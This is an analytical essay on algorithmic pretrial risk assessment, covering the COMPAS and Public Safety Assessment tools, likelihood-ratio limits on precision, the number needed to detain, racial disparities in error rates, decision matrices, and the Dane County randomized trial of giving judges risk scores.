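In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson compared these thresholds with results from *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), which followed 5,575 people released from jail before trial. Among the 578 whom COMPAS rated high risk for violence, 2.5 percent were rearrested for a violent offense within a month. Stevenson and Mayson calculated that a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to avert one violent offense. By the median answer, jailing them would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

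The 2.5 percent comes from about 14 people. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 1.5 to 4 percent, which means between 25 and 70 detentions per offense, so even the low end is far above one.

Several assumptions lie behind the figure of 40, and they don't all push it the same way:

- Harm grows evenly with time. If the first day is five times as bad as each later day, two weeks in jail requires a 53 percent risk instead of 47, and a single day requires a 15 percent chance of an assault on that day.
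- Every violent rearrest is as bad as a serious assault. Many are probably less serious and a few are much worse. If one in a hundred were a murder, and a county counted a murder as 100 assaults, the average harm would nearly double, and 20 detentions would avert as much harm as one assault.
- Rearrests capture all the violence. If the police made an arrest for only half of these crimes, the true risk would be 5 percent and the figure would again be 20.
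- Jail causes no later crime. Prison Policy Initiative cites research from Harris County, Texas, in which people detained for at least a week on misdemeanor charges had 11 percent more new misdemeanor charges within a month of their bail hearings than people released. If a month in jail raised the later risk of a violent offense by one percentage point, the net benefit would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 points, and the court would need 67 detentions.
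- Everyone is alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel's formula assumes that a detention does the same harm to each defendant, that the court cares only about average results, and that detaining one person doesn't change the value of detaining another.

Even if two or three of these assumptions proved wrong and correcting them strengthened the court's case, the median respondent would still reject the detentions. A county that put a much higher value on preventing an assault might accept them.

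### How good a flag would have to be

COMPAS might be a poor tool. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) asked how good any tool would have to be for its violence flag to reach a given precision.

The argument needs only the base rate, written π, and the likelihood ratio, LR, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. In a group of any size, the number of correct flags is proportional to recall × π, and the number of wrong flags to the false positive rate × (1 − π). Dividing one by the other:

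correct flags ÷ wrong flags = LR × π ÷ (1 − π)

A precision of α means that this ratio equals α ÷ (1 − α). To reach at least that precision, the flag therefore needs:

LR ≥ [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

Pollanen puts violent felony rearrest before trial at 2 to 5 percent in most places. At 3 percent, 97 people will not have such a rearrest for every 3 who will. To reach 50 percent precision, the tool must therefore flag people who will have one at a rate at least about 32 times (97 ÷ 3) its rate for everyone else.

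| Base rate | LR for 25% precision | LR for 50% | LR for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |

Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve likelihood ratios of 2 to 6. Among 10,000 defendants, 300 of whom would have a violent rearrest, a tool with a ratio of 4 might flag 40 percent of those 300 and 10 percent of the other 9,700. It would flag 120 people correctly and 970 wrongly, for a precision of 11 percent. To reach 50 percent precision while still catching those 120 people, it would have to cut its wrong flags from 970 to 120.

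The 50 percent mark comes from civil cases, where a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of dangerousness, and judges in an old survey put that standard at about 75 percent on average. Pollanen rightly uses these percentages only as analogies, because a judge can be quite sure that a defendant poses a 20 percent risk, and the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk.

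The formula, which Pollanen calls a "universal precision bound," is Bayes' theorem rearranged, and Pollanen acknowledges that epidemiologists have long used it. It is a barrier because of evidence that real tools have ratios between 2 and 6. That evidence is weaker than the theorem, because Pollanen calculated the ratio directly from only one dataset, and the rest is published AUC values, from which one can only guess the ratio.

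But other studies support the low figures. The COMPAS violence flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 at one month and 3.2 at twelve months, based on case counts from Blomberg and colleagues. The Public Safety Assessment's violence flag did worse in Multnomah County, with a ratio below 2 based on the arrest rates Lovins and Magnuson found.

A tool's likelihood ratio also depends on the cutoff. Stricter cutoffs generally have higher ratios, so a tool that fails at its usual cutoff might pass at an extreme one. For example, it could flag 6 of the 10,000 defendants and be right about 3, which would pass but miss 297 of the 300. That would do little for public safety, but a court that wanted to detain only a handful of people might accept it.

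Flagging more people than will have the outcome also limits a tool's precision. In Severson and colleagues' New Mexico data, the violence flag applied to 13 percent of defendants, and about 6 percent of defendants had new violent activity. Even if the flag had applied to all of that 6 percent, its precision would have been at most 46 percent.

Evidence from a hearing can add information that the score lacks. Suppose a flagged defendant has a 12 percent risk of committing violence, and the prosecutor then proves a specific threat of a kind that is ten times as common among people who go on to commit violence as among those who don't. If the threat is independent of what the tool counted, the risk rises to about 58 percent. Pollanen's formula applies to judges as well as to software, but it doesn't rule out evidence this strong in court.

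### The COMPAS figures and recalibration

For the direct calculation, Pollanen used data on 4,743 people from the ProPublica dataset. COMPAS's high-risk flag for violence had a recall of 39.6 percent and a false positive rate of 9.2 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (95 percent interval, 3.1 to 5.8). Precision was 47 percent, just below the 50 percent threshold for "more likely than not."

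Precision was that high because the base rate was 17.3 percent, under a broader definition of violence than pretrial studies typically use. With the same likelihood ratio of 4.3, precision would be 18 percent at a base rate of 5 percent, 12 percent at 3 percent and 8 percent at 2 percent. These projections assume that COMPAS would predict violent felonies before trial as well as it predicted the broader outcome, which nobody has shown. The ratios of 2.5 and 3.2 from people released before trial suggest it would do somewhat worse. The ProPublica data also have the faults that Bao and colleagues listed, so 4.3 is a rough figure.

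Developers often respond to disappointing scores by *recalibrating* them, which means rescaling them so that, for example, the predicted outcome occurs for about 20 percent of people given a 20 percent risk. Pollanen proves that this can't raise the likelihood ratio. If the rescaling keeps everyone in the same order, the rescaled cutoff flags the same defendants as the old one, so recall, false positive rate and precision stay the same. Some methods also merge neighboring scores, which removes a few possible cutoffs but doesn't create better ones.

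Recalibration is still worth doing. A court can't compare a risk with D ÷ H if the tool gives 50 percent when it should give 12 percent. Correcting the estimate may stop the court from jailing someone on a false belief that the threshold has been met, though it won't help the tool identify more of the people who are dangerous.

### The number needed to detain

Doctors describe a treatment by how many patients must take it for one to benefit. Pollanen adapts this into the *number needed to detain*, or NND, the number of flagged people a court must detain to prevent one violent offense:

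NND = 1 ÷ precision

A violence flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 flags 6 people for each true positive at a base rate of 5 percent, 9 at 3 percent, and 13 at 2 percent. Pollanen wants courts to print this number on every report that carries a violence flag.

NND is connected to the threshold because detaining a flagged group does more good than harm only if NND is smaller than H ÷ D. A judge who jails people under a flag with an NND of 9 is therefore treating the crime as at least nine times as bad as each detention. Someone could hold that view if the crime is a shooting and the detention lasts a week, but it is hard to hold if the crime is a bar fight and the detention lasts six months.

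Some New Mexico legislators wanted rebuttable presumptions of dangerousness for whole classes of defendants. Such a presumption makes the defense show that a defendant is safe to release, where normally the prosecutor has to prove danger. In *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) checked what had happened to more than 15,000 felony defendants whom judges in Albuquerque's county had released. They found that the broadest proposals would have jailed 20 or more people to prevent one violent felony, which was little better than jailing released defendants at random.

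The Public Safety Assessment did better. Among released people with both its highest risk score and its violence flag, 7 percent faced a new violent felony charge, an NND of about 14. Another 22 percent or so faced some lesser new charge, and 71 percent faced none. (Moore and colleagues call the 71 percent a false positive rate, but it is a share of the people flagged, not of the people without a new charge.)

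The number needed to detain (NND) is a limited guide to policy because it ignores how long detention lasts. In Blomberg and colleagues' data, 12.5 percent of the people flagged for violence had a violent rearrest within twelve months, so jailing them for a year would give an NND of 8. Jailing them for one month would give an NND of 40. The year-long detentions have the lower NND but require 96 months in jail per offense prevented, compared with 40 for the one-month detentions. A court that reports NND should also report the months in jail per offense prevented.

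Detention can also meet a county's standard on average but fail it for some of the people detained. Suppose a county holds that a rearrest is eight times as bad as a detention, so it would accept an NND of up to 8. The invented tool's low threshold has an NND of 7, so it seems to pass. But the NND is 4 for the high band and 9 for the medium band, so the court should detain only the high band.

Wheeler suggests that a county could choose its threshold by the total number of crimes it will tolerate. In just under 3,000 cases from the ProPublica data, his model predicted 1,200 new crimes if the court released everyone. Keeping the total to 200 meant detaining 1,500 people, which put the threshold at 36 percent. Voters may find a total easier to judge than a ratio, and a county can later compare the prediction with what happened. Wheeler thinks this model predicted too many crimes. A cap on crimes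 also does not account for how much jail is worth imposing to meet it, so the county would still need to compare 36 percent with D ÷ H.

### The people nobody observed

All these figures describe people whom judges released. Liu and colleagues discuss bail as an example of *selective labels*, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes we can observe. If judges detained the most dangerous defendants, the true base rate is higher than the one in the data.

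Pollanen considers this the strongest objection to the paper and gives three replies. In the first, Pollanen accepts that the true rate may be higher, which would lower the likelihood ratio a tool needs, and concludes that this makes the analysis "more conservative." That conclusion is backwards, because a higher rate would mean the paper has overstated the likelihood ratio a tool needs.

The second reply is much better. When Pollanen doubles the base rate from 3 to 6 percent, the ratio needed for 50 percent precision falls from 32 to about 16, which is still well above 6. A tool with a ratio of 6 would reach 50 percent precision only at a base rate of 14.3 percent. If judges released 80 percent of defendants and 3 percent of those had a violent rearrest, the overall base rate would be that high only if 59 percent of the detained defendants would have had one after release. Pollanen cites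 a study of randomly assigned judges in which releasing borderline detainees raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. Borderline detainees are not the most dangerous ones, but this result gives little reason to expect a rate near 59 percent.

Doubling the base rate doesn't correct the likelihood ratio, which also comes from released people and may be too low. Judges had already detained the flagged defendants who looked worst in person, leaving those who had somehow reassured them. But even with a ratio of 12, twice the top of Pollanen's range, and a base rate of 6 percent, precision would be only 43 percent.

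In the third reply, Pollanen argues that if detained people really are far more dangerous, judges can already spot them without a tool, and if they are not, the tool's flags are mostly wrong. This oversimplifies, since judges and tools may detect different things, and a tool could also help by identifying detained people who would be safe to release. The argument still has some force against jailing more people because of a score.

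Moore and colleagues avoid most of the problem by asking only whom a new law would detain in addition to the people judges already detain. Judges released those additional defendants, so their outcomes are in the data. A county can do the same check with its own records if it is considering adding a detention rule, but not if it is considering replacing its judges' decisions altogether.

### When the answer is no threshold, or something milder than jail

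Since the threshold is D ÷ H, anyone who thinks a month in jail is worse than the crime should never support a month in jail to prevent one such crime, however certain the prediction. That is the position of at least a quarter of the people in Stevenson and Mayson's survey. Their answers on serious assault lead to very different policies:

| Place in the ranking of answers | An assault is as bad as | Threshold for a month in jail |
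|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5 days | None |
| Median | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th percentile | 6 months | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | 2.4% |

The people whom COMPAS flagged for violence had a 2.5 percent risk over a month. A respondent at the 90th percentile for fear of assault would narrowly favor jailing them, but one at the 75th percentile, who still fears assault far more than most people do, would not. The claim that no existing tool can justify detention is therefore true for the median respondent and a clear majority of the others, but it depends on their values as well as on the tools.

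The table also treats release without conditions as the only alternative. In The Appeal, Stevenson and Mayson argue that detention is not justified unless no less restrictive measure can reduce the risk enough. The same algebra can include such a measure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a month of electronic monitoring is as bad as three days in jail and prevents 30 percent of assaults. For someone who equates an assault with six months in jail:

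- Monitoring is better than plain release above a risk of 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 6), or 5.6 percent.
- Jail is better than monitoring only if preventing the other 70 percent of assaults is worth the extra 27 days, which takes a risk of 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 6), or 21 percent.

Without monitoring as an option, this person's threshold for jail was 17 percent. Adding monitoring raises that threshold, because jail is now justified only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs its extra cost. At a 2.5 percent risk, the respondent at the 90th percentile preferred jail to release without monitoring, but prefers monitoring to both because it prevents almost a third of the expected harm at a tenth of the cost of jail. For the median respondent, monitoring becomes worthwhile at a 33 percent risk, and jail never does.

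The real figures for monitoring are uncertain. In *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, Yang (2017) considered electronic monitoring a promising alternative to detention but called the evidence scant. Losing a job because of a monitor would do more harm than three days in jail.

A field experiment with the Public Safety Assessment provides some evidence for mild measures in general. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) compared cash bonds with signature bonds, which require no money up front. It varied the weight given to bad outcomes, such as a missed hearing or a new crime, and to unnecessarily harsh decisions. Whatever the tool's guidelines had recommended, the signature bond was the better choice in the vast majority of cases unless bad outcomes were given much more weight than needless harshness. Because the comparison was between two kinds of bond,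 it is relevant to jail only where defendants couldn't pay the cash bond.

D also differs from one defendant to the next. Yang warns that tools which recommend detention for high-risk defendants don't account for the possibility that they are also "high-harm," meaning that jail hurts them most. If a month in jail does twice the usual harm to a defendant who would lose a place in drug treatment, the threshold for that defendant is twice as high. Someone with a 20 percent risk could then have a stronger claim to release than someone with a 15 percent risk, and no single cutoff on the score would get both cases right.

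## Who sets thresholds in practice, and what follows in court

Counties that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) put their thresholds in a grid called a decision matrix, which turns each pair of scores into a recommendation. Judges can ignore the recommendation, so a county has to check whether the thresholds are sensible and whether they change what happens in court.

### From scores to a recommendation

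The PSA's scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own matrix. The one from the City of New Orleans works like this:

1. Pretrial staff calculate the defendant's two scores, for missing court and for a new arrest.
2. They find the cell where the two scores meet, which gives a risk level from I to V.
3. If the defendant has the violence flag, they add one level.
4. They look up the recommendation for that level. Level I means release without supervision, Level II adds administrative supervision, and Level III adds standard supervision.

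Everyone with the highest missed-court score is at Level V, the top level, whatever their new-arrest score. A defendant can therefore reach Level V without a violence flag, mainly by missing hearings.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015), now Arnold Ventures, issued a matrix for Arizona courts that adds the scores for missed court and new arrest. A total of 2 to 5 means release on the defendant's own recognizance (a promise to return), and a total of 6 to 8 means release with conditions. The hypothetical 21-year-old from the first section scored 4 on both scales, for a total of 8 and a recommendation of release with conditions. A defendant with 5 for missed court and 3 for a new arrest gets the same total as one with 3 and 5. Adding the scores at this later step brings back the combined score that Gouldin criticized.

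Charges can also change the recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of someone with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge. That person scores very low on the PSA, so a recommendation based on the scores alone might include few conditions or none. Many jurisdictions therefore place people with certain violent charges at a higher level, or the highest, regardless of their scores.

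Tuolumne County's rules (California Courts, 2024) let pretrial staff raise the level by one for a serious or violent offense. The rules for Nevada and Sierra counties (California Courts, 2024) accompany a different risk tool but allow the same one-level increase for domestic violence, sex crimes against a person, arson, robbery, and any offense involving a weapon.

Raising the level for a charge lowers the threshold for everyone who faces it. This is reasonable if the charge suggests that a new crime would be more serious, because a greater harm justifies acting at a lower risk. It is harder to defend as a prediction of whether the person will commit a new crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges gave the current charge too much weight. The judges treated low-risk people with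 serious charges as high risk and released high-risk people with minor charges. A county that adds charge-based increases may be building the same error into its matrix.

### Who wrote Dane County's matrix

Dane County, Wisconsin, is the best-documented case. In the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) explains that local stakeholders write the matrix to reflect statutes, court rules and policy preferences. The Dane County Criminal Justice Council set up a group on pretrial practice in July 2014, after a team of local officials attended a policy forum in Washington, according to the council's *Pretrial Services Subcommittee* page.

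*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) lists the people who attended dozens of meetings before the tool's launch. They included the clerk of the court and a deputy, the district attorney, two public defenders, a jail administrator, a pretrial social worker, two judges, a court commissioner and a county policy official. Prosecution and defense were well balanced, but nobody on the list attended as a former detainee or a crime victim.

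The commissioner was Jason Hanson, who went on to conduct most of the county's bail hearings. Hanson looked first at the missed-court score and paid less attention to the matrix. He suspected that its recommendations came from a debate about community standards that people may not have had enough time to prepare for. A matrix should come from such a debate, but too little time is a good reason to distrust the result. Hanson also doubted the definition of violence behind the PSA's flag. It covered offenses with words like "shove" in the statute but, he said, did not cover firing a gun into a building.

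The matrix also fit poorly with Wisconsin law, which at the time limited bail to the amount needed to make the defendant return to court. The matrix's recommendations for money bail were based partly on a new-arrest score.

Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *Public Safety Assessment PSA Visualizations* (2021) compares what the matrix recommended with what commissioners ordered.

| | Recommended | Ordered |
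|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (no money up front) | 56.8% | 71.0% |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| $501 to $2,500 | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| Over $2,500 | 28.8% | 6.1% |

The matrix recommended the highest bail in 2,327 cases, and commissioners ordered it in 495. Even if all 495 orders followed a recommendation, commissioners chose something milder in at least 1,832 of the 2,327 cases, or about 79 percent. The table doesn't show whether the county had set this threshold far too low or its commissioners were far too lenient, but a gap this large should have prompted a review of the matrix. By 2021 the county was moving to a new one.

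### One threshold, different error rates

A matrix gives the same result for two people with the same scores and charges, whatever their race, but it can still produce very different numbers of errors in different racial groups. In the invented example below, the tool is equally well calibrated for both groups. The police rearrest 25 percent of people in the high band, 10 percent in the medium band and 5 percent in the low band in both groups. The groups differ only in how many people are in each band.

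| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the high, medium and low bands | 100, 300, 600 | 300, 400, 300 |
| Rearrested | 85 | 130 |
| Precision, flagging only the high band | 25% | 25% |
| Recall | 29% | 58% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 26% |

Among people who would not have been rearrested, those in Group B are three times as likely to be flagged as those in Group A. The tool also misses 71 percent of later rearrests in Group A and 42 percent in Group B. No adjustment can remove both differences while keeping precision equal, because when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool with equal precision must have unequal recall, unequal false positive rates or both.

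The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. If the court flags the medium band as well, the false positive rates rise to 38 percent for Group A and 67 percent for Group B. The gap grows from 18 percentage points to 30, but the ratio of Group B's rate to Group A's falls from three to less than two. Someone could therefore defend either threshold by choosing whether to report the difference or the ratio. *Evaluating Fairness of Algorithmic Risk Assessment Instruments* (Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that conclusions about the fairness of real pretrial tools depend on where researchers split the scores.

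A court could equalize the false positive rates by using a higher threshold for Group B, but it would then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their race. A single threshold is easier to defend if the risk estimates are accurate, but that is a large assumption when the outcome is an arrest. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, an advocacy site, describes a study by Kristian Lum and Tarak Shah of the tool that New York City used for supervised release. The tool failed many common fairness tests, including limits on false positives, especially for Black defendants. Lum and Shah also questioned whether felony rearrest was a fair outcome to predict, given racial disparities in arrests. A tool can be perfectly calibrated to biased arrest data, so a calibration test would not reveal the bias.

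The US Justice Department has moved its risk thresholds for federal prisoners partly to reduce racial disparities. Under the First Step Act of 2018, it uses a tool called PATTERN to sort prisoners into four categories, from minimum to high risk of reoffending. Prisoners in the lowest two categories can generally use credits from prison programs to move to home confinement or supervised release sooner, so the threshold between low and medium risk matters most. The department released PATTERN in 2019, revised it in 2020 and changed the category thresholds again in 2022.

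Moving such a line can narrow the gap in eligibility between the invented groups. If only the low band qualifies for early release, 600 people in Group A and 300 in Group B are eligible. If the medium band also qualifies, 900 and 700 are eligible. The gap narrows because Group B has more people just above the old line. Of the 700 newly eligible people, 70 would be rearrested. Nobody's score or risk has changed. The department has changed its judgment about how much risk to accept, which is legitimate if it says so.

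The First Step Act also requires a yearly review of the system, which must compare reoffending among similarly classified prisoners from different demographic groups. This is a good rule, but it mainly checks calibration, so a system that produced the results in the invented example would pass despite the two groups' very different false positive rates.

### How heavier policing lowers precision

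The groups in the last example had different rearrest rates, but Pollanen shows that precision can differ even when two groups commit violence at the same rate, if the police watch one of them more closely. People in the closely watched group, including those who will never be violent, end up with more arrests, pending charges and missed court dates on their records.

Pollanen models a tool that counts such markers and flags anyone with enough of them. Suppose a tool checks five markers and flags people who have at least three. It is used in two neighborhoods of 1,000 people, and in each neighborhood 50 people will go on to commit violence. Each of these people has a 50 percent chance of having any given marker. For everyone else, the chance is 20 percent in the lightly policed neighborhood and 30 percent in the heavily policed one.

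| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong flags | 55 | 155 |
| Precision | 31% | 14% |

A fairly small difference in policing more than halves the precision. Adding markers can increase the difference in false positives. With ten markers and a threshold of six, the false positive rate in the heavily policed neighborhood is 7.4 times the rate in the other neighborhood, up from 2.8 times. Pollanen proves that this ratio grows exponentially with the number of markers, and gives an example in which precision differs sixfold.

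The result depends on assuming that policing adds markers only to the records of people who will not be violent. Pollanen accepts that it may also add them to the records of people who will be, which would narrow the gap. If the 50 violent people in the heavily policed neighborhood had a 60 percent chance of each marker, the tool would catch 34 of them and its precision would rise to 18 percent. The markers are also independent in this example, but they are not in real criminal records. These numbers are invented, as are Pollanen's, so they show the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size in any real county.

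Recalibrating the scores within each neighborhood would not fix this. A county could drop the markers that depend most on where police patrol, such as old arrests for minor offenses, and see whether precision improves. It should also publish precision separately for heavily policed areas, because a judge who hears that 31 percent of flags are correct will have the wrong rate for defendants who live there.

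### How judges use the scores

Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges handling pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. The judges used the risk scores selectively. Several relied on them most when short of time, even if they doubted the scores' accuracy. One judge would go straight to the score when handed a file with no chance to read it. Another found very high and very low scores useful but got little from the ones in between, so a committee's choice of threshold between two middle groups might have no effect on that judge.

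Judges also overruled scores when they thought a charge was more or less serious than the score implied. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because the man had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine. Both decisions may have been right, but in each the judge replaced the committee's threshold with a personal one.

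Third, judges used scores to protect themselves. They feared releasing someone who then hurt a person and appeared in the newspaper, and nobody held them to account in the same way for detaining someone harmless. By citing a score, they could shift some of the blame onto it. One judge admitted citing the score to justify a release that the victim opposed. When a score was politically unhelpful, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave their own reasons.

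These are the judges' own accounts, and only some of the eligible judges took part. Esthappan also observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Those observations support the description of what judges said in public, but determining what they would have decided without a score requires an experiment.

### The Dane County experiment

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County gave commissioners the PSA printout in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. Case numbers had nothing to do with the defendants, so any large difference between the two groups would be an effect of the printout.

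Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. Decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. These are the figures for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest:

| | With printout | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% | −13 points |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 30% | 19% | +11 points |
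| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% | +2 points |

New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, new violence, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

An earlier analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), used interim data on 1,891 cases to test whether the printout helped commissioners make fewer mistakes. It counts a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then gets into trouble, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, but randomization makes it possible to estimate the printout's effect.

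Suppose each half has 1,000 cases. Without the printout, 180 people get a signature bond and are rearrested, and 570 get one and are not. With it, the numbers are 172 and 568, so there are 8 fewer mistakes of the first kind. Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would not be rearrested on a signature bond, and 2 fewer of them got one with the printout. So 2 more must have received cash bail needlessly, and the total number of mistakes has fallen by 6. The researchers can calculate this change without knowing how many needless bail orders there were in either half.

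In the real data, the printout left the rate of mistakes about the same. Following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions than the commissioner made alone, mainly because it would have meant more needless cash bail. Replacing the commissioner with a large language model would also have led to worse decisions. The result for the recommendations partly reflects the choice of thresholds, because Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the whole system, including the matrix. A matrix that recommended cash bail less often might have done better with the same scores.

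The experiment also shows why a county should not judge a tool by how often judges agree with it. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when they had the printout and 69.9 percent when they did not, so the tool increased agreement by 5.6 points. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges with access to the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but that is the figure for cases without the printout.) In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations, but that alone is little evidence of influence.

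User satisfaction is no better a guide. Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. He told Greiner he would be "astonished" if the printout turned out to have no effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not separate people well in Dane County, where actual rates of missed court were surprisingly similar across scores. The second is that bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would get into trouble on a signature bond but not with low cash bail. If a court picked people at random, it would have to require cash bail from about 20 to prevent one failure. Liu and colleagues described this problem as targeting risk instead of benefit, and changing the threshold would not solve it.

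The trial has limits. One commissioner made most of the decisions, and he thought he had become better at guessing the scores when he had no printout, which would make the cases with and without printouts more alike. The choice was also only between kinds of bond, so the results provide little evidence about jail. In the interim data, the margin of error on a difference in outcomes was about 4 percentage points either way, enough to hide a modest benefit. The final report covers more cases and still shows no benefit.

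### Evidence from other places

The wider evidence is more favorable to the tools but weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly lower odds of reoffending (0.85). They call both reductions small, but the first is large enough to cut a hypothetical detention rate of 40 percent to about 30 percent. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dane County, for example, sped up its first hearings ten months before it introduced the PSA and started sending text reminders about a year into the trial, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the effects of both changes to the PSA.

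Laboratory studies also find small effects. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing a tool's advice. In another, people who saw a tool's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the tool alone.

Simulations have predicted much larger benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine learning model's could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. Their crime measure was mostly missed court dates, and their model was more sophisticated than the PSA, which adds up points. The largest difference from Dane County is that the simulated court always followed the model, while real judges can overrule it.

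A study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to make good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predicted misconduct. A county that counts every override as a failure would discourage the judges who improve on the algorithm as well as those who do worse.

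### Changing the threshold can change the judge

Calculations of a threshold usually assume that judges will respond to a flag in the same way wherever the line is. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that they may not. In one of their models, a judge has a limited capacity for high-risk warnings and follows fewer of them as they become more common. The chance that the judge follows the next recommendation is:

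baseline − f(share of earlier cases with a high-risk flag)

where f is some increasing function. Take the invented tool from the first section, which flags 12 percent of defendants at its high threshold and 52.5 percent at its low one. Suppose a judge would otherwise release everybody, starts out willing to follow 60 percent of flags, and loses half a percentage point for every point of defendants flagged. At the high threshold, the judge follows 54 percent of flags. At the low threshold, it is 34 percent.

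The low threshold still changes more decisions overall because it produces many more flags. But the tool flags the 120 people in the high band at both thresholds, and the judge acts on about 65 of those flags at the high threshold and only about 40 at the low one. Adding medium-risk people to the list has made the judge pay less attention to the people the county was most worried about.

Raji and Liu simulated this with the Dane County data, trying cutoffs from 3 to 6 on the PSA's scale. At lower cutoffs, the tool recommended detention more often and had a smaller measured effect on decisions. The accuracy of those decisions barely changed. The simulation assumes that judges tire of warnings, so it can't be evidence that they do. The assumption is plausible because doctors have shown similar fatigue with sepsis alerts.

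Under another of their models, the Dane County trial may have underestimated the tool's effect. A judge who sees a score in only half of all cases may ignore it to stay consistent, and would take it more seriously if it came with every case. Raji and Liu suggest giving some judges the tool in all their cases and others in none.

The correction would probably be small in Dane County. In the cases without a printout, the matrix recommended cash bail about 11 percentage points more often than the commissioner ordered it. If seeing every printout made a commissioner 15 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation, the share of defendants with cash bail would rise by another 0.15 × 11, or less than 2 percentage points. If judges tire of warnings, the trial's design instead overestimates the effect.

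### A routine for reviewing the threshold

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of risk tools, and most of what a county needs for this is cheap to record at the time and nearly impossible to reconstruct later. For each case, staff should log:

- the inputs, the scores, the version of the matrix and its recommendation
- any increase in the level because of the charge, who made it and why
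- whether the judge had the score before deciding
- the decision, and a short reason if it differs from the recommendation
- when the defendant actually left jail, since someone with a low cash bail may be unable to pay it
- every missed date and new arrest before the case ended, with the charge and what became of it

The county should also keep calculating scores in a random share of cases without showing them to the judge, as Dane County did. Otherwise it will know how often judges agree with the tool, but not how often they would have agreed without seeing the scores.

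The Dane County Criminal Justice Council lists three "must-have" measures to publish: the shares of defendants who appear in court, stay free of new arrests, and are released by the court. These measures describe the whole system and would look the same if the tool did nothing. The council's draft quarterly report (Dane County Criminal Justice Council, 2020) also put recommendations beside decisions, which is more useful for judging a matrix. A county should add the number of correct and wrong flags at each threshold, by race and gender. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), a validation study from South Dakota, includes separate tests for race and gender. The county's report should also name the people who approved the matrix and include any objections they raised.

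Yearly rearrest rates fluctuate when the group is small. If 120 people a year are in the high band and a quarter of them are rearrested, the 95 percent interval runs from about 17 to 33 percent, so a drop from 25 to 20 percent in one year is no reason to change anything. Rearrest for violence is much rarer, so a county may need to combine several years of data.

When the figures change, the county has to work out whether to revise the score cutoff or the acceptable level of risk behind it. Suppose a committee wants phone check-ins for anyone with at least a 30 percent chance of missing court, and people in Group 4 miss court 33 percent of the time. If text reminders lower that rate to 22 percent, check-ins should start at a higher group. Staff can make that correction without the committee because its 30 percent threshold hasn't changed.

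Other changes should go back to the committee, including the defendants, victims and residents on it:

- **The consequence of a flag changes.** A matrix that the committee approved for phone calls should not start to justify ankle monitors or jail without a new decision.
- **The law changes** what judges may consider, or which charges count as violent.
- **Judges regularly depart from a recommendation,** as they did with Dane County's highest level of bail. The committee should hear their reasons before deciding whether to move the line.
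- **Errors fall much more heavily on one group** than the committee expected when it approved the threshold.
- **An experiment finds no benefit.** The committee then has to ask whether the measures it is recommending work at all.

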